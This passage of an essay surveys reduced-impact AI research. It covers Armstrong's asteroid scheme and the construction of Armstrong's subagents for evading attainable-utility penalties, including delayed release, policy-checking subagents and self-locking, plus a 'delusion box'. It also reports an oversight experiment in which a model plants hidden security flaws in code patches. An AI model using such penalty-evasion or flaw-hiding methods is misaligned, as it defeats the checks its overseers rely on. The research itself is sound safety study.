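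Armstrong proposed instead that Z should pass only if no better category agrees with it on one side of the line. "W XOR F" fails because it agrees with "no eruption" whenever F is true, and "no eruption" has a variance of zero. The rule is also meant to exclude a category that is sensible most of the time and grue-like otherwise. Armstrong wasn't certain that his definition excluded everything he wanted it to.

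Even a perfect version of the criterion would let the AI use the news reports. "The newspapers report the president's death" is a natural category in this sense, because people can learn about the newspapers and the president separately. The criterion excludes variables that contain F in disguised form, but Armstrong needed a second restriction to exclude variables that happen to correlate closely with F.

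### The asteroid again, with robots that can look around

Armstrong added a limit the same day in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. The probability of any combination of values of the allowed variables may change by a factor of no more than 100 in either direction between F and ¬F. Newspaper reports of a death that didn't happen would easily exceed this limit. The flags, share prices and summit would each change in probability by a factor of 45, which is within the limit, but together they would exceed it.

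The limit also addresses a weakness in the follow-up, where AI X had little reason to prepare its robot for situations that almost never arise under its assumption. Armstrong distinguishes a perfectly nice AI, which behaves well under every combination of the variables, from an "expectedly nice" one, which may fail in rare combinations. Designers can realistically hope only for the second kind, but combinations that are rare given F may be common in reality. With the limit, if the combinations that make the AI fail have a total probability of one in a million given F, their probability given ¬F is at most one in 10,000.

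In the new version of the asteroid scheme, each AI writes the motivation of a robot instead of sending coordinates. The robot moves around for a while, sees things, interacts with them and then physically aims the laser. For AI Y, F is the event that AI X is off. Y wants its robot to set the correct y-coordinate, and given F it has a strong motive to keep its impact low. Y must write the robot's goal using only allowed variables. To judge which variables are natural, it uses a theoretical random sample of the state of space at the moment both AIs are turned on. Armstrong specified a sample that the AI can't physically affect because he had noticed that a powerful AI could change which categories are natural. It might smash all the clocks, hide objects in boxes and install "bleen detectors" everywhere, until bleen was easier to observe than blue.

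AI Y's robot will almost certainly meet the robot that AI X has built. Given F, the chance of their meeting is tiny, so the meeting breaks the hundredfold limit and can't appear in the goal of Y's robot. Y's robot therefore has no reason to change its behaviour when it sees X's.

Armstrong also made the asteroid less certain to hit and the laser less certain to work, so that correct aim cuts the chance of a collision by a factor of about 10. For example, if the chance falls from 50% to 5%, the chance of a miss rises from 50% to 95%, and both changes are well within the limit. "The asteroid hits Earth" is then an allowed variable, and the robot's idea of low impact covers worlds in which the planet survives. This also weakens the objection about the Ponzi scheme, because AI Y now expects an even chance that the world will survive whatever the laser does, so a fraud that would continue afterwards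 counts against it. However, the method can't use a perfect laser on an asteroid that is certain to hit.

The limit needs an extra condition to handle variables that combine two facts. For example, a variable might be true if a coin lands heads and it is raining, or if the coin lands tails and the other robot is present. With a 50% chance of rain, its probability is 0.25 given F and 0.75 given ¬F, a modest factor of three, even though it carries information about the forbidden meeting. Armstrong therefore excludes any variable that can be split into natural parts that change more than the whole does.

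Armstrong lists two ways the scheme could fail gracefully. The AI might find no way to build a low-impact robot under these restrictions and do nothing, or it might evade the attempt to increase its impact and remain a low-impact AI that achieves little. The dangerous failure would be a hole in the rules against splitting variables, which would leave the AI's behaviour given ¬F undefined. He notes that nothing would then push the AI towards harm or restrain it from causing harm.

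### A hundredfold increase in the risk of nuclear war

A commenter called Slider thought the robot would refuse to aim. AI Y knows that aiming is harmless given F, but its robot has to reason the same way whether or not F is true, so it must allow for a working x-robot that would turn correct aim into a very large impact. Slider's comments led Armstrong to correct a mistaken sentence in the post. He accepted that aiming correctly and having low impact conflict when F is false, and said the construction was an attempt to extend both motives to that case anyway. This leaves open which motive would determine the robot's behaviour.

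Another reader asked whether the robot's goal could be to build a machine with source code S. The code is the same whether or not F is true, so "a machine with code S exists" seems to be a suitable variable, even though S might be the code of a superintelligent AI that starts a nuclear war only if F is false. Armstrong replied that the rules would exclude this variable, because a later nuclear war would be evidence of the machine's existence if F was false but not if F was true. The reader pointed out that the same argument excludes "the y-coordinate is correct", because a laser destroying the asteroid is evidence of a correct y-coordinate only if AI X was on.

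Armstrong agreed that "the laser destroys the asteroid" couldn't be an allowed variable. He said "the asteroid hits Earth" could be, because its probability changes only by a factor of 10. But if a change that small is acceptable for the asteroid, it is also acceptable for a war. He concluded that all the work on natural categories really served to limit how much the probability of major events could change, and that a factor of 100 was far too large, since it would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of nuclear war to become 1 in 100. This "might be the fatal flaw", according to one reply in the thread.

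Armstrong's patch was to lower the limit to 2 and exempt the deflection. A week later, somebody either announces that the asteroid has missed or doesn't. The AI compares worlds with the same announcement, so a world in which the laser deflected the asteroid has to resemble one in which it missed by itself. A 1 in 10,000 risk of war could then at most double, to 1 in 5,000. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar method for stock-market advice. If the operators multiply their fortune by ten within a year, they announce that the advice was good, and the penalty compares worlds in which they make that announcement. This is safe only if the operators have a reasonable chance of getting rich without the AI. Likewise, the asteroid must have a reasonable chance of missing by itself.

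The patch removes the hundredfold risk for a single use, but the limit applies separately to each pair of AIs, so seven uses that each doubled the risk of war would multiply it by 128. Armstrong had considered a series of AIs that each slightly raise the probability of a good outcome, but he wasn't sure how to stop them from raising the probability of bad outcomes too. He gave the patch only in a comment, and he added a note at the top of the post saying that it was unclear and that he would need to redo it soon.

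Armstrong and Levinstein are similarly cautious in the paper. To get round the unpredictable behaviour of robots that can see each other, they hope that an AI could form general concepts of low impact given F, such as "don't take over the world", and that its subagent could apply them when F is false. But the paper points out that the concept "if F, nothing happens; if not, a nuclear war starts" also describes low impact as long as F holds. Armstrong and Levinstein would like to rule out such disjunctive concepts, but write that this "turns out to be hard", and they cite Armstrong's posts on presidents and grue as research still in progress. Armstrong later worked on the wider question of how to extend concepts to new situations, which is the subject of the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

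## What later research on impact penalties kept and dropped

Armstrong left the asteroid scheme unfinished in 2015, but in 2020 he encountered its central problem again in attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty that Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli had proposed. This method penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Seizing a power station would help an agent with almost any goal, and wrecking a workshop would hinder it with many, so the penalty should discourage both without anyone having to list the harms.

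### Attainable utility preservation

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of research on impact penalties, write the penalty as

R(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it is considering and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is the score the agent could expect on goal i if it took that action and then did its best at goal i. The sums run over every goal in the set, and these goals need not be related to what people want. The agent then subtracts μ times this penalty from its score on the task, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.

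To illustrate the penalty with invented numbers, suppose a robot earns 1 for fetching a parcel, μ is 2, and the set contains three goals on which the robot could score 10 each if it did nothing.

| Action | Attainable scores | Penalty | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch the parcel through an open door | 10, 9, 10 | 1/30 | 0.93 |
| Smash a machine on the way | 4, 10, 10 | 6/30 | 0.60 |
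| Steal the building's master key on the way | 16, 15, 17 | 18/30 | −0.20 |

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could do, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein had measured facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. It therefore penalizes the robot most for stealing the key, which breaks nothing but makes the robot more powerful. Naiff and Goel call penalties of this kind "indexical". A subagent can exploit the penalty's focus on the agent's own abilities.

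### A subagent that waits two turns

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works through the problem in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. The agent, a robot, earns 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty uses a single other goal, getting a robot onto a red button. If the agent is d moves from the red button, its attainable score on that goal is γᵈ, where γ is a discount for delay. With γ = 0.9, the score is 0.43 from eight moves away and 0.48 from seven. The parts of a second robot lie nearby.

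Suppose the penalty compares each action with doing nothing for that one turn. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, whatever its subagent is doing, so the penalty can only restrain the agent while it is building the subagent. The agent assembles the subagent, a second robot, without legs, programs it to stay still for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants, and then attaches the legs. The penalty depends on how soon the agent could reach the red button if it set off immediately. With a two-turn head start, the agent could get there just as fast as before, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. The agent then stands still forever, and the subagent is free to act after two turns.

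DeepMind researchers had tried to catch delayed effects by projecting both worlds several turns ahead before comparing them. The projection has to assume that the agent will follow some policy (a rule for choosing actions). Armstrong's agent gets around the penalty by programming the subagent to check whether the agent follows that policy. If it does, the subagent preserves the agent's ability to reach the red button and otherwise acts freely. If the agent departs from the policy, the subagent immediately acts without that restriction. The penalty is zero because the agent keeps its abilities in the projection, but in reality the agent departs from the policy and releases the subagent. This workaround fails if the assumed policy is to do nothing and the agent actually does nothing, because the subagent can't tell the projection from reality.

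Armstrong doesn't mention the asteroid in this post, but the subagent resembles the robot that is safe only while AI Y is off. In both cases the designers score impact in an imagined world, and a robot that can tell the real world from the imagined one can behave well only in the imagined one. The gridworld agent is worse in one respect, because it earns more by building a robot that escapes the penalty, whereas AI X had no reason to prefer a dangerous robot. The observer C from the follow-up might also struggle. It would find the condition in the second program, but an instruction to wait two turns doesn't mention the agent, the penalty or the red button.

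### Limits on gaining power and on losing it

A stricter baseline is the world in which the agent never acts. Armstrong first considers a penalty that counts only gains in ability. The agent starts eight moves from the red button and is penalized if it comes any closer. A short corridor to the blue button takes 9 turns but passes the red one, so to avoid the penalty the agent has to take a winding corridor of 28 turns. With γ = 0.9, the detour cuts its reward from 0.39 to 0.05. If the agent builds a subagent and sends it through the short corridor, the agent itself stays eight moves from the red button and incurs no penalty. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

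The trick works only if the agent gives up control. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!" as it passed the red button, the agent would be one move from achieving the red-button goal and would be penalized. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to release a robot that it can't call back. Designers might want to count the subagent's abilities too, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot whose program takes it past the button with a boulder whose momentum does the same, and asks what it would mean to suppose that either had gone south instead.

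The subagent is still partly restricted under this baseline. If its route ran over the red button, the agent could get the button pressed just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. The subagent may therefore come close to pressing the button as long as it doesn't press it, while the agent may not even come close. Armstrong describes this as sliding from attainable utility preservation back to the long list of measured quantities that he and Levinstein had proposed.

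Penalties for losing ability are harder for a subagent to get around. In another layout, the agent starts 15 moves from the red button and has to give its legs to the subagent. Without legs it can't reach the button, so its attainable score drops from γ¹⁵ to zero. An independent subagent can't restore the score, because it either stays off the button and leaves the score at zero or steps on it and uses up the only reward there. An obedient subagent avoids the penalty, but only because the agent can still get the button pressed, which is the ability the penalty was meant to preserve.

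| Baseline | What the penalty counts | What a subagent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing this turn | Any change in ability | Complete freedom after a short wait |
| The same, projected ahead under a policy the agent doesn't follow | Any change in ability | Complete freedom once the agent departs from the policy |
| The agent never acts | Gains in ability | Goes where the agent can't, but must not press the red button |
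| The agent never acts | Losses in ability | No way round the penalty |
| The agent never acts | Gains and losses | A way round in some cases, if it obeys the agent only in part |

For the last case, Armstrong gives the example of a person who has to keep little cash but never lose access to it. The person spends the cash and carries a bank card. He also imagines an agent that builds a powerful subagent and has itself locked in a box inside the subagent. The subagent promises to obey the agent in certain circumstances, which never occur. A subagent isn't strictly necessary. A robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button, because it could no longer step onto the button.

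These results come from small examples and some mathematics, whereas a realistic penalty would use many goals at once. Armstrong expected a powerful agent to cope with the extra constraints, since a human had already found ways around the simple ones. The agent also only needs to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. He thought the results were a bigger problem for attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an agent's power, than for relative reachability, a DeepMind penalty for losing the ability to reach other states of the world.

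### Whether low impact is the right aim

One reader of the 2020 post compared the subagent to a child who breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on the child's age and many other factors, and the reader expected a robust penalty to need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. In a separate discussion, however, he accepted that an agent could gain catastrophic power without triggering his original penalty if it used a "delusion box", a device that holds its measured abilities constant. He referred readers to Armstrong's posts on subagents.

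By then Turner was working on a variant that penalises an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. Victoria Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability with colleagues at DeepMind, objected that it would penalise an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory for reading biology textbooks, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, unless the pandemic helped it design more viruses. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, asked how an agent could work towards any goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants many paperclips this month but forbids any increase in capacity. Shah couldn't tell whether repairing a broken machine or making the staff work longer hours would count as an increase, and asked what the rule would mean for an AI trying to cure cancer. Turner conceded that these were good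 questions.

Krakovna had raised a more basic objection in an earlier exchange with Turner. She thought low impact was the wrong aim, because people want advanced AI for the high beneficial impact it could have, and she preferred to work on avoiding side effects. Turner agreed that low impact couldn't secure a good future by itself, because sooner or later somebody would set the permitted impact too high. He wanted low-impact AIs to serve as technical advisers that would help people design a stronger and safer AI. This is another way to get a high impact from low-impact AIs, except that people, rather than a second AI, use the answers. It also faces the difficulty that Armstrong and Levinstein had noticed with any AI that can foresee the effects of its own advice.

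Naiff and Goel accept Armstrong's conclusions about subagents and extend them. An agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a subagent. Limits on losing ability also weaken as an agent gains power, since a very powerful agent can do enormous things and still keep all its old options. They point out that the list of measured quantities avoids the subagent problem, because a change in the world alters those quantities whoever causes it. This favours the penalty in the asteroid scheme, although AI X applies it only to worlds where AI Y is off.

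Naiff and Goel also quote a 2021 argument from Armstrong that counts against his earlier hopes. An AI might calculate that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A useful measure of impact therefore has to reflect what people care about, even though the low-impact approach was supposed to make this unnecessary. Naiff and Goel think such a measure could still be easier to learn than a full account of human values, because people who disagree about whether an event is good often agree that it is important. They say, for example, that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

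### What recent papers take from Armstrong and Levinstein

Later authors mostly cite Armstrong and Levinstein for the idea of penalising change relative to a baseline. Naiff and Goel also use several of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures and their warning about choosing μ. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, cite Armstrong and Levinstein as an example of research that compares an agent's effects with a world in which it takes no action. Marklund and colleagues instead use such a world to judge how bad an outcome is, on a scale from the value of never deploying the agent down to the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. None of these works, nor the three discussed next, combines low-impact AIs to do a large task.

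Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, groups Armstrong and Levinstein with other work on low-impact actions. Osogami objects that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, since they require someone to observe the state of the world, which isn't possible for an agent working in an open-ended setting. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision. Penalties based only on the agent's abilities can also leave out effects on other people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user in randomly generated gridworlds. The assistant reduced a bystander's influence over events in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on the set-up.

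Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, took the form of Turner's penalty out of the gridworld. They replaced the attainable scores with ratings from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its ratings and those of a cautious default action. They also adjust μ after every action instead of fixing it in advance:

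new μ = μ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises μ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it was instructed to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch, which never contained a planted flaw, was the default.

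| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerated rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerated rate of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Tolerated rate of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but with a target of 5% it kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the cautious rule from the unrestricted one. The loss was smaller in text adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced them from 30% to 8.2%, but reward fell by about a quarter.

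Overman and Bayati partly answer Osogami's objection, though their version no longer measures the agent's power. It also deals with the choice of μ only where failures are tolerable, because the controller learns from harm that has already happened. Their theorem limits failures beyond the target to (μ* − μ₀)/η + 1, where μ₀ is the starting weight and μ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If μ* were 3, an agent that started at zero with η = 0.3 could fail 11 times more than the target allows. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A robot that behaved well until some condition changed would be a particular problem, since each harmless action would lower μ before the robot did any damage.

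### Unread answers and moved coins

Armstrong kept the device of rewarding an AI only in a situation that almost never arises. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* describes a question-answering AI that earns reward only when no human sees its answer. The drawback is that its answers describe a world without its advice. If people ask it for next month's price of a share, it forecasts what the price would be if nobody read the forecast. That doesn't matter for the coordinates of an asteroid, but a forecast of an epidemic would leave out every precaution people took because of the forecast.

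Armstrong's other line of work concerns how to extend safe behaviour to new cases. He told AXRP that an AI's goals can break down when the concepts behind them no longer hold together, which he calls model splintering. Concept extrapolation means carrying those concepts over to the new situation. In one of his examples, an AI learns from pictures in which every smiling face appears with the word "happy" and every unsmiling face with the word "sad". It then meets smiling faces with the word "sad" and has to work out whether its goal was about the faces or the words. In 2015, Armstrong had looked for a definition of natural categories that would exclude the wrong concepts automatically. With concept extrapolation, the AI instead produces several candidate goals, and a person can choose between them.

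In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested ACE, an algorithm of this kind, on a simple platform game. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. A standard agent learns to go right, and often runs past the coin when it is somewhere else. ACE explores levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there, and identifies two goals that fit its training. It can then cautiously pursue both, or have a person choose which of two images deserves a high reward. Fortune (2023) reported that ACE needed 50 examples with the coin moved before it learned the right goal.

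Armstrong's team compared the agents with one that randomly walks or jumps to the right. The standard agent beat this baseline by a small margin, the cautious version of ACE doubled that margin, and the version that asked one yes-or-no question more than quadrupled it. That is a clear improvement from a single answer, but the game has few plausible goals and mistakes do no harm.

One reader argued that any AI able to do science would notice that two goals fitted its training and would test which one was right, so the dangerous AIs would be the least likely to make this mistake. The argument holds only if the AI wants to pursue the goal its designers meant, and AI X could understand that goal exactly and still have no reason to pursue it.
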